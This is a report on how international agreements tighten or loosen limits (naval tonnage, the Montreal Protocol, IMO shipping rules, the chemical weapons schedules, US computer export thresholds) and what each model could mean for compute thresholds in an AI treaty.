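Navy General Board gives the *Yamato*'s standard displacement as more than 69,000 tons, but that is close to what the ship weighed on trials with fuel aboard. It had 18.1-inch guns, though the Japanese navy officially called them 16-inch. Japan broke no treaty by building it, since its treaty obligations ended in 1936, whereas Germany and Italy gave false figures for ships they were bound to limit.

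Germany's understated tonnages affected the ratio as well as the size limit. The United Press Association's *German Navy* took a list of ships from the German naval annual for 1938, with the battleships at 35,000 and 26,000 tons, and described the programme as conforming to the 35 per cent ratio. Germany's four new battleships totalled almost 149,000 tons, about a fifth more than the 122,000 it had declared.

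British ministers expressed confidence in public. Hansard records that Duff Cooper told MPs in April 1938 that Germany was keeping to the agreement, and that another minister said in May 1939, days after Germany denounced the agreement, that Britain had received particulars of all the latest German ships. Officials had some reason to doubt other navies. When an explosion forced the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British could see that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit, but did not make an issue of it. According to Navy General Board, accusing a government of cheating meant accusing it of breaking international law, and nobody had solid enough evidence for that.

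Most of the proof came after the war. The Admiralty acquired most of the important German naval archives when the war ended, according to *Allied and Enemy War Plans and Dispositions*, a chapter of the British official naval history. American investigators confirmed the size of the *Yamato* and its guns after Japan surrendered in 1945. In 1938 the Americans and British had thought the Japanese ships would be at least 43,000 tons. They were right that Japan was over the limit, but they based their new limit on an estimate that was about 20,000 tons too low.

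### Whether the clauses restrained anyone

The clauses of 1936 arguably kept Britain, France and the United States bound to one another. In March 1938 the Americans wanted no limit at all, but by May they had accepted one, largely because of British arguments, as Hull acknowledged. Without Article 25 they could have announced their ships and gone ahead, but the three months of talks gave the British time to argue. All three governments stayed in the treaty, and three more powers adopted the new limit within about five months. The limit may also have held the Americans back a little. The *Iowa* came out smaller than its first sketches, and after war ended the treaty, the United States planned its next class, the Montanas, at about 60,000 tons.

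The dates support a less flattering reading, that the clauses only recorded a race already under way. Japan laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937, three months before anyone asked for assurances. American designers wanted bigger ships for speed, and the United States then named the limit itself. Britain's docks and budget kept its ships near 40,000 tons, and France had promised to stay at 35,000 unless a European rival went higher.

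This second reading better explains the size of the ships. The clauses did achieve something narrower, which was to keep a common limit among the three members, though it is hard to know how much that limit mattered between them. According to a British comment reprinted in *Strength of Navies*, another Papers Past report, larger American ships were no reason to build larger British ones, since war with America had long been inconceivable. Britain and France needed the ceiling mainly to restrain the navies of continental Europe, and for that they had to rely on what Germany told them. The *Bismarck*, which Germany laid down in July 1936, was over the old limit from the start.

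## The Montreal Protocol: limits tightened by vote without ratification

The naval treaties had several rules for raising a limit between conferences but none for lowering one, whereas the governments that signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 expected to lower theirs. The Protocol limits chemicals whose chlorine or bromine destroys the ozone layer, a band of gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs ultraviolet light from the sun. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists the changes the parties made to these limits in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. No government had to ratify the changes before they took effect.

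### The limits of 1987

The protocol mainly targeted five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK Treaty Series, 1990) capped each developed country's consumption of them at its 1986 level from July 1989, 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports. A country calculated its total by multiplying the tonnage of each gas by its ozone-depleting potential, a measure of how much ozone the gas destroys, and adding the results. It could therefore use more of one CFC if it used less of another. For halons, the bromine compounds in fire extinguishers, the protocol only froze consumption.

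Halving the use of CFCs could not stop the damage. CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years on average and CFC-12 for about 100, so the gases keep building up until emissions fall to the small amount that breaks down each year. In the 1980s that would have taken a cut of roughly 85 per cent. *Twenty Questions* (2022), a primer from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, charts the level of ozone-destroying chlorine in the upper atmosphere under each version of the rules. Under the 1987 version, the level keeps rising for decades.

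The negotiators knew their deal was a compromise. The United States had wanted a cut of about 95 per cent and the European Community little more than a cap on production, and scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, which a British team had reported in 1985. The parties therefore named elimination as their ultimate objective and agreed to review the limits from 1990. They also made the 50 per cent cut automatic unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided to stop it.

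### Adjustments and amendments

Article 2(9) of the Protocol lets the parties adjust the limits on any chemical already listed. The secretariat must circulate a proposal six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties must try for consensus, and if that fails they can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Under the original 1987 text, that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the listed chemicals, which gave the largest users great weight. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* replaced that condition with a requirement for separate majorities among developing and developed countries. The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus.

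An adjustment binds every party six months after the UN Secretary-General circulates it, unless the parties choose another date. In practice, the wait from adoption is a little longer because the notice takes time to send out. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records that a set adopted on 7 December 1995 took effect on 5 August 1996. A government cannot opt out by objecting, as it could under tacit acceptance. It can only leave the Protocol, which it may do after four years with a year's notice, and Finke found that no state ever has.

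To add a new chemical, the parties need an ordinary amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The adjustments adopted at the London meeting of June 1990 took effect in March 1991, while the amendment adopted at the same meeting took effect only in August 1992. The need for ratification also limits later adjustments. When the parties brought forward the end date for carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that they had listed in London, the change bound only the states that had accepted the London Amendment.

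Amending the Protocol can be slow, as it was for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Manufacturers replaced CFCs with these gases, which do not harm ozone but strongly warm the climate. Governments first proposed listing HFCs in 2009 but agreed to do so only in 2016, through the Kigali Amendment.

Trade rules put pressure on states to accept the limits. Parties must ban imports of a listed chemical from non-parties, and the Protocol treats a state as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted.

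### How the end date moved

The limits on the five original CFCs moved furthest in the first five years. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), from a US agency's collection of treaties, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (1992) give the new steps for developed countries:

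| Version | Limit as a share of 1986 consumption | End date | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | None | January 1989 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997 | 2000 | March 1991 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994 | 1996 | September 1993 |

Between 1987 and 1992, the limit for 1996 fell from 80 per cent to zero. The Copenhagen meeting also moved the phase-out date for halons forward from 2000 to 1994, and that for methyl chloroform, another solvent, from 2005 to 1996.

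The larger governments were often voting for what they already planned to do. The CFC phaseout date agreed at Copenhagen matched a commitment President Bush had made for the United States in February 1992, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Accelerated Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1992).

Later adjustments dealt mostly with other chemicals. In 1997 the parties set 2005 as the year developed countries would stop making methyl bromide, a pesticide. In 2007 they turned to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less harm to ozone than CFCs and had replaced many of them. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6* required developed countries to cut HCFCs by 75 per cent by 2010 and 90 per cent by 2015, and to stop in 2020. Developing countries, which had faced no cuts before 2040, now had to freeze their use in 2013, cut it by 10 per cent by 2015,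 35 per cent by 2020 and 67.5 per cent by 2025, and stop in 2030 except for a small amount for servicing.

The same procedure can loosen a rule. Developed countries could still use up to 0.5 per cent of their old HCFC level until 2030, but only to service existing cooling equipment. In 2018 the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2* added fire-protection equipment, solvents for making rocket engines and sprays for treating burns to the permitted uses, without changing the 0.5 per cent limit.

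### The assessment panels

Article 6 requires the parties to assess the limits at least every four years, using reports from panels of experts. There are now three panels. One covers atmospheric science, and another covers the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, judges which uses of a chemical have workable replacements. Many of its members have come from the industries that use the chemicals, so they know what those industries can do.

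The panels reported shortly before most of the large changes: in 1989 before the London meeting, in 1991 before Copenhagen, in 1994 before the 1995 adjustments, and in 2006 before the HCFC decision. The 2018 change also followed advice from the technology panel, which had found that HCFCs were still needed in fire protection and a few niche uses.

The science plainly mattered, although timing alone does not prove that the panels caused the changes. India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* attributed the Copenhagen decision to reports that ozone was disappearing faster. The panels cannot change a limit, so a government that dislikes their findings can still resist a change in the meeting. Their eleventh scientific assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

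### Why governments accepted tighter limits

Industry found substitutes faster than the drafters had assumed in 1987. *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*, a law journal article, argues that even the modest first limits created a market for alternatives, and that many businesses complied at no cost or even at a profit. Each tighter limit made the next one cheaper to meet. But some substitutes caused problems too, so the parties later had to limit HCFCs and then HFCs.

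Developing countries got more time and money. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person could delay compliance by ten years. After a review in 1995, the parties counted those ten years from the London schedule rather than the stricter Copenhagen one, so developing countries had until 2010 instead of 2006 to end CFC use. Factories in developed countries could also keep making limited amounts of CFCs for them until 2010.

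The Multilateral Fund, created by the London Amendment, pays the extra costs that developing countries incur in complying. These countries have some leverage over funding, because if one notifies the secretariat that it cannot comply for lack of money or technology, the parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it before their next meeting. In 2007 the parties agreed to faster HCFC cuts on the understanding that funding would be "stable and sufficient". In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million is unspent money from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The previous three-year total was $965 million.

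In the hardest cases, the parties can exempt production for uses that they agree are essential. For CFCs, the main one was asthma inhalers. Existing stocks can be used without an exemption because the Protocol limits production and trade, not use. *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, in the text as it stood in 2018, also excludes recycled chemicals and any chemical already inside a product from its definitions. An owner could therefore keep running an old refrigerator and refill it with recovered gas. This form of grandfathering let governments avoid a fight with millions of owners, but it allowed decades of leaks.

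Another exemption, in place since the London Amendment, covers chemicals that a factory uses up entirely as raw material, or feedstock, for other products. Some of this feedstock escapes anyway. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) estimated that ending these emissions could bring chlorine and bromine in the atmosphere back to 1980 levels almost four years sooner. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports newer research in which feedstock emissions and space debris delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

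### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The protocol required every party to stop making CFCs by 2010, apart from exempted uses. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, a NOAA chemist, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that someone was apparently still making them. The concentration of CFC-11 in the air had fallen at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, then the decline slowed by about half. At the same time the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew, which suggested new emissions in the north. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, although changes in air circulation might explain up to half of that increase. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and leaks from old foam and refrigerators should have been shrinking.

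Finding the source required monitoring stations close to it. In 2019 Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which lie downwind of China. They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. They could not locate the source of the rest because large parts of the world have no station near enough. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam, largely because it was cheap.

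China stepped up its inspections, and the emissions fell. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008–2012. Emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level. But some of the illegal gas is still inside foam and will leak out for decades.

The Protocol's reporting system missed all this because it relies on figures that governments supply. Scientists outside that system detected it, but only about six years after it began. Such outside monitoring may be weakening. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) relays a World Meteorological Organization warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery, and in November 2026 the parties failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring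 stations. They still cannot explain why the air contains more HFC-23 than countries report emitting. This gas is a by-product of making HCFCs, and some factories once made more HCFCs to earn credits for destroying the HFC-23.

### Baseline years

When a limit is a percentage of past output, a country that produced more in the baseline year gets a higher limit. A government can exploit this by raising its output mainly if the baseline year isn't over when the parties choose it.

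| Limit | Baseline years | Year agreed |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs, developed countries | 1986 | 1987 |
| CFCs, developing countries | 1995–1997, or 0.3 kg per person if lower | 1987 |
| HCFCs, developing countries, old rule | 2015 | 1995 |
| HCFCs, developing countries, new rule | 2009–2010 | 2007 |
| HFCs, most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 2016 |
| HFCs, most developing countries | 2020–2022 | 2016 |
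| HFCs, some developing countries | 2024–2026 | 2016 |

By 1987 it was too late for countries to inflate their 1986 figures, though they could add the output of certain plants they had already begun to build. Developing countries had eight years to raise their CFC baseline, but the 0.3 kilogram ceiling limited what they could gain. The old HCFC rule was the most generous, with twenty years between the decision and the baseline and no ceiling. The 2007 adjustment cut short the time countries had to raise their HCFC baseline, and the parties also paid for surveys to make the new figures more reliable.

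There is no good evidence that a government deliberately raised its output to gain a higher limit. The totals cannot settle the question, because rising demand for air conditioning would have increased HCFC and HFC use in these years anyway. Chinese refrigerant makers sold some HFCs at a loss in 2020–2022 to win market share, because they expected Beijing to divide its quota among them according to their output in those years. They were competing with each other rather than with other countries, but such extra output also raises the national baseline. The pandemic had the opposite effect, and several developing countries complained that their baselines were too low as a result.

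### What an AI agreement could borrow

An AI agreement could copy the Protocol's expert panels and regular reviews. The Vienna Convention of 1985, the framework treaty behind the Protocol, committed governments to research without requiring any cuts. Finke's plan to settle the relaxation conditions during an agreement's first five years follows that model, but Finke argues that AI develops too quickly to start without binding limits, so those would have to come first.

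The Protocol's timetable would also be too slow for AI caps. A proposal needed six months' notice, and an adjustment took effect eight to ten months after that, so the process took at least fourteen months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, it would drop to about a quarter in that time, and to about an eightieth in the four years between reviews. The distinction between adjustments and amendments could also cause delay. If a treaty listed only pre-training compute, its members could lower that cap by vote but would have to ratify an amendment to cover post-training.

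Remote monitoring would be harder to reproduce for AI. A Korean station can detect CFC-11 from Shandong whether or not China cooperates, but a training run releases nothing that a distant instrument could use to count its FLOP. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but their images don't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An AI agreement would need inspectors or monitoring devices inside data centres, and governments would have to let them in.

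Substitutes are a problem too. A company that gave up CFCs could sell a replacement to the same customers. An AI developer that gives up larger training runs can improve its algorithms instead, but better algorithms produce the capabilities the cap is meant to hold back.

CFCs also mattered little to national defence. Armed forces did depend on halons to put out fires in aircraft and tanks, but they could keep using existing stocks. Governments see advanced AI as a source of military power, so under binding votes the United States or China would have to let other states limit that power. Even under the Montreal Protocol, no major producer has had to accept being outvoted.

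## Shipping rules and chemical weapons lists: amendments that take effect unless states object

The main shipping treaties let amendments take effect by tacit acceptance, so a state that objects can opt out of a change, which it could not do under the Montreal Protocol.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that writes the rules for world shipping, devised this procedure because the previous one had stopped working. Under the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties accepted it. Governments adopted amendments in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*. A government that did nothing, whether because it opposed the change or because its parliament was busy, in effect counted against it. In 1974 the members wrote a new convention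 that included all the amendments.

### From committee vote to binding rule

The 1974 SOLAS convention and MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, allow most of their technical annexes to be amended by tacit acceptance. A proposed amendment circulates for at least six months before a committee open to all parties votes on it. The rules below come from the SOLAS text in i-law's *2003 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life* and the MARPOL text in a South African law, the *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986).

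| Rule | SOLAS | MARPOL |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to adopt | Two-thirds of those voting, with a third of all parties present | Two-thirds of those voting |
| Time to object | Two years, or another period of at least one year | At least ten months |
| Objections needed to block | More than a third of parties, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage | A third of parties, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage |
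| Entry into force | Six months after the objection period | Six months after the objection period |
| Still needs explicit acceptance | Main articles; chapter on surveys and certificates | Main articles; new annexes; any annex change for which the committee chooses it |

IMO says amendments usually take effect 18 to 24 months after adoption. In April 1988, a year after the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Belgium with its bow doors open, IMO's safety committee adopted new rules for ferries of that type. They took effect in October 1989, according to i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*.

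A government can opt out of an amendment without trying to block it for everyone. Under MARPOL it can object or, to stay out without open opposition, declare that the amendment needs its express approval. Under SOLAS it can also postpone the change for a year. But if a government objects to a SOLAS amendment, other governments need not recognise its ships' safety certificates on the matters the amendment covers. A cargo ship has to call at foreign ports, so its owner may gain little from the home government's objection.

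### The Net-Zero Framework

In 2023 IMO's members agreed to cut shipping's greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by or around 2050. They planned to do this mainly through the Net-Zero Framework, an amendment to MARPOL's Annex VI on air pollution. It would cover ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce about 85 per cent of the industry's emissions. *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026) describes its two clean-fuel standards, which would become stricter every year. A ship that missed the higher standard would pay a fee into a fund run by IMO, and one that also missed the lower standard would pay more. The fund would reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries with their costs.

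The marine environment committee approved the draft in April 2025. American diplomats had walked out and threatened "reciprocal measures" against any country that backed it, but 63 delegations still backed it. Many others abstained, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by BIMCO, an international association of shipowners. Approval only allowed the text to circulate. The members were to adopt it at an extraordinary session in October, and tacit acceptance would then bring it into force in late 2027, just before ships had to start counting their emissions on 1 January 2028.

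At that session some states proposed explicit acceptance, which MARPOL lets the committee choose when it adopts an amendment. This would have shifted the burden from the framework's opponents to its supporters. Annex VI has 108 parties, according to IMO, so under tacit acceptance opponents would have needed objections from 36 parties, or from parties with half the world's tonnage, to stop the framework after adoption. Under explicit acceptance supporters would have needed 72 parties with half the world's tonnage to accept it. A government under pressure from both sides could then also have voted for the framework and quietly never accepted it.

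Many members backed the proposal, while others insisted on the usual procedure. BIMCO points out that the fixed dates in the draft assumed a sixteen-month wait. With explicit acceptance, the framework would probably have entered into force much later, if at all, and some of its duties might then have applied to years already past.

The committee never voted on the question. As a vote approached, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49 with 21 abstentions, according to Global Trade Review's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading” after talks postponed*. Any IMO member can vote on the committee's procedure, but only the parties to Annex VI can adopt an amendment. The 127 states in this vote outnumber those parties, so at least 19 states with no vote on the framework itself took part in the decision to postpone it.

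The United States had threatened tariffs and port taxes before the meeting. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* reports that supporters also came to doubt they could win decisively enough, since objections from states with half the world's tonnage could still overturn the result. The tonnage test gives great weight to countries where foreign owners register their ships, such as Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which together register more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage. The United States registers very little, so it could not block an amendment by objecting alone, but it could put pressure on states that could.

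Opponents gained ground over the following year, although the framework came through a round of talks in September 2026 largely intact (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026). In November, Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, told an industry convention that the framework "cannot be adopted, will never be enforced" (Ship & Bunker, *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"*, 2026). The United States wanted a single fuel target, no carbon tax and no IMO fund.

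Several delegations also argued that compulsory payments fell outside Annex VI, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). This was a serious legal argument, because MARPOL requires an amendment to relate to the substance of the annex it changes, and a new annex would need explicit acceptance. IMO's lawyers, however, had advised that the parties could use Annex VI if they chose to.

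The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and used the day reserved for the adoption vote to continue negotiating. It agreed only on an outline for a new legal text, which members will discuss in April 2027. Under this outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

The outline is also weaker. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes a single emissions standard that would later split into two, with no date for the split and no figures. Companies that missed the standard could invest in cleaner shipping, and possibly earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. Members are also considering a periodic review of the required cuts based on how much clean fuel is available, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face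 hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026).

Arsenio Dominguez, IMO's secretary-general, defended the decision not to force a vote. He said a result that sacrificed unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification. Tonga replied, in effect, that members were only postponing the same fights until the next session.

Tacit acceptance was meant to overcome inertia, and it does so when governments have no strong objection to a rule. But the Net-Zero Framework had determined opponents, who knew that after adoption their silence would count as consent, so they had a strong reason to stop the vote itself. Perhaps the procedure mattered little, and American threats would have defeated the framework under explicit acceptance too, only more slowly. But the support for changing the procedure suggests that many governments were unwilling to let a charge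 on their shipping take effect without a decision at home.

### The chemical weapons schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the treaty names it. Its Annex on Chemicals lists substances in three schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may check. Schedule 1 has the tightest controls and covers nerve agents and other chemicals that have little or no peaceful use.

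Ordinary amendments to the convention are very hard to pass because a single vote against one at the amendment conference defeats it, and every party that voted for it must then ratify it. Article XV provides a simplified procedure for changes of an "administrative or technical nature" in the annexes. This procedure must also be used for all changes to the Annex on Chemicals. It cannot be used to change some provisions, including the rules for challenge inspections, which one party can demand at short notice on another's territory.

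The simplified procedure starts when a party sends its proposal to the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who has 60 days to evaluate it. The 41-member Executive Council then recommends adoption or rejection, within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If no party objects in the next 90 days, the recommendation stands. If any party objects, the proposal goes to the next annual conference of all the parties, which tries for consensus and can otherwise decide by two-thirds of those voting. An approved change takes effect for every party, including any that objected, 180 days after the director-general gives notice of it.

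The parties had never changed the schedules before the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England. In March of that year, someone used a nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury in June killed a woman. OPCW's laboratories confirmed the poison's identity. It was one of the Novichok agents, a group the Soviet Union had developed, and was not on any of the schedules.

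In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia proposed five groups in November. Both proposals covered the poison used in Salisbury. The Council recommended the first proposal on 14 January 2019 but did not adopt the Russian one in a vote on 25 February. Many members accepted four of the Russian groups but doubted that the fifth met the criteria for Schedule 1, according to Richard Guthrie's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019) in CWC CSP-24 Report, a bulletin for non-governmental groups. On 9 April Russia objected to the Council's decision on the first proposal and Burundi to its decision on the second, so both proposals went to the conference.

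The four sponsors then held consultations that included OPCW staff. On 24 September Russia dropped its fifth group, and on 27 November the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. Delegates applauded, according to CWC CSP-24 Report's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). The changes took effect in June 2020, almost twenty months after the first proposal. Without an objection, they could have taken effect in about a year.

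Russia had good reason to settle, because it would probably have lost a vote. In June 2018 the parties had outvoted it to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. McLeish records in *Chemical arms control and disarmament* that two days after the compromise on the schedules, they outvoted it again, by 106 to 19, on a budget that paid for this work. The Western sponsors also gained, since a unanimous decision carried more weight than a divided one and the four remaining Russian groups did them no harm.

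The Novichok case is still an easier test than the shipping one. Using these agents as weapons was already illegal, and hardly anyone had a lawful business making them. Listing them added declarations and inspections but took little away from any government that was complying with the treaty.

### What these rules would mean for a compute threshold

If an AI treaty put its compute threshold in an annex, its drafters would have to decide which changes count as technical. The shipping dispute shows the risk of leaving that to interpretation. The treaty could state that the threshold and the definition of training compute can be amended through the simplified procedure, as Article XV does for the chemical schedules.

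Changing a threshold could still have major effects, however, even if the threshold is called technical. Lowering a cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP could prevent a company from training its next model, which makes it more like a charge on shipping than an addition to a list of poisons. Drafters could limit how far the simplified procedure may move the number, perhaps to a factor of three a year, which roughly matches the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume. The parties could then use this procedure to hold capability about level, but would need an ordinary amendment to go further.

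Under an opt-out like MARPOL's, little would change if a state without large data centres rejected a lower cap. But if the United States or China rejected it, the other would be unlikely to keep to the new limit alone. Shipping copes with objectors partly because their ships need foreign ports. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a rule letting members bar models trained above the new cap from their markets, but the objecting government could still use those models for military purposes. Opting out of an amendment that raised a cap would not protect the objector, because it would keep the lower limit while its rivals trained larger models.

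If changes bound objectors too, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States would probably ask for a veto, or for votes weighted by computing capacity, as MARPOL weights objections by tonnage. The United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity, so a rule that let the owners of half of it block a change would give it a veto in practice. If objections were counted only by state, a third of the members could block a change that both Washington and Beijing wanted, even if none of them had a leading AI developer.

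The burden of objecting also matters less when a treaty has few members. With 108 parties, tacit acceptance spares supporters from having to collect 72 acceptances. In a two-member council, which Scher and colleagues propose to begin with, each member can already block a change, so the procedure would mainly save the two governments from ratifying each new number at home. That could still save a lot of time, because two governments that met regularly could reasonably set an objection period of a few weeks. They would then need an emergency power like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft only for changes that could not wait that long.

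## Compute thresholds in US and EU law and how they are updated

No treaty caps training compute yet, but the United States and the European Union have both written compute thresholds into their own rules. The United States also has earlier experience with such limits. For decades it controlled exports of fast computers using a performance threshold that officials had to keep raising.

### The MTOPS limits

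In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to export fast computers to many countries. Officials rated each machine by its composite theoretical performance, an estimate of speed based on the design of its processors and measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). At the start of the decade, anything above 195 MTOPS counted as a supercomputer, but within a few years many desktop PCs were faster than that. In February 1994, the Clinton administration raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS.

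From 1996 the US government sorted countries into tiers by level of concern. Tier 3 included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. Congress intervened after American supercomputers turned up at Russian and Chinese military research sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. A November 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling a Tier 3 country a computer above 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second). The President could raise that level, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report justifying the change.

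These are some of the levels that followed for Tier 3:

| Level | Report to Congress | In force |
|---|---|---|
| 6,500 MTOPS | 26 July 1999 | About January 2000 |
| 28,000 MTOPS | 30 August 2000 | 26 February 2001 |
| 85,000 MTOPS | 19 January 2001 | 20 March 2001 |
| 190,000 MTOPS | Early 2002 | Early 2002 |
| 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) | 3 February 2006 | 24 April 2006 |

In July 1999 the administration promised to review its limits every six months because processors were improving so quickly (Federal Register, 2000). A new notification level took effect only after 180 days, about when the next review was due. Licensing levels had no such wait. In October 2000 the government let companies sell computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries without an individual licence, but they had to keep giving notice of these sales until late February 2001, according to the Bureau of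 Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000).

According to *Senate Hearing 106-596*, computer exporters wanted a shorter wait, while national security officials had serious concerns about shortening it. Congress cut the wait to 60 days. President Clinton sent a report under the new rule on his last full day in office, so the 85,000 level replaced the 28,000 level, which had taken effect only 22 days earlier.

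The government also had to keep several thresholds consistent, and it sometimes missed one. The general control level followed a list shared with other exporting countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls. Its members agreed on a new level in December 2002, but the United States took another year to raise its own from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to the *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the successor to the Bureau of Export Administration. In 2006 the bureau admitted that a figure of 500 MTOPS in its rules on processing licence applications had been "repeatedly overlooked" while the main level went up several times.

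### How clusters undid the measure

A cluster is a group of computers linked by a network to work on one problem together. The export limit applied to each computer shipped, so a foreign buyer could import ordinary machines that needed no licence and link them into a cluster far faster than the limit. By the time the United States reviewed its controls in 2004 and 2005, Chinese clusters of this kind were among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers.

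The MTOPS formula could not separate these clusters from vector computers, the machines that worried officials most. A vector computer applies one operation to a whole row of numbers at once, which suits demanding scientific and military simulations. The formula treated a collection of cheap processors as equal to a vector computer with the same theoretical total, and arguably understated what the vector computer could do. A limit high enough to exempt the ordinary machines would therefore have exempted many vector computers too. The formula also counted operations on short numbers, which cheap chips had gained for sound and video. This could overstate the chips' scientific performance by up to a factor of two.

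The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. The new formula counts only high-precision calculations, in trillions per second, and multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for all others. The new limit was 0.75 of these "weighted teraflops", which a vector computer reached at a peak of about 0.83 trillion calculations a second and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion.

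Officials had considered other measures since 1999, such as counting processors or including the speed of the connections between them, but these were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. Even after officials had a formula, the change took a year. The United States proposed the new limit to the Wassenaar Arrangement in April 2005, the members agreed in December, and the American rule followed in April 2006.

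The law required the President to explain how foreign militaries could use the computers that a higher limit would free from licensing. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the 2006 report did not explain this adequately. Since 2002 the government had attached extensive conditions to the export of 29 computers, and under the new limit all but one could go to China, India or Russia without a licence. The Defense Department replied that a full analysis was impractical because military uses were too varied and the technology changed too fast. GAO had found similar faults in the reports justifying earlier increases, which took effect anyway. The waiting period therefore slowed the increases but did not make the government show that they were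 safe.

Better algorithms threaten a FLOP threshold because they let developers reach high capability with training compute below the limit. Clusters similarly let buyers get high performance by combining machines that were each below the limit on single machines.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first American compute threshold for AI models, requiring companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It directed the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions for reporting regularly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the threshold had changed.

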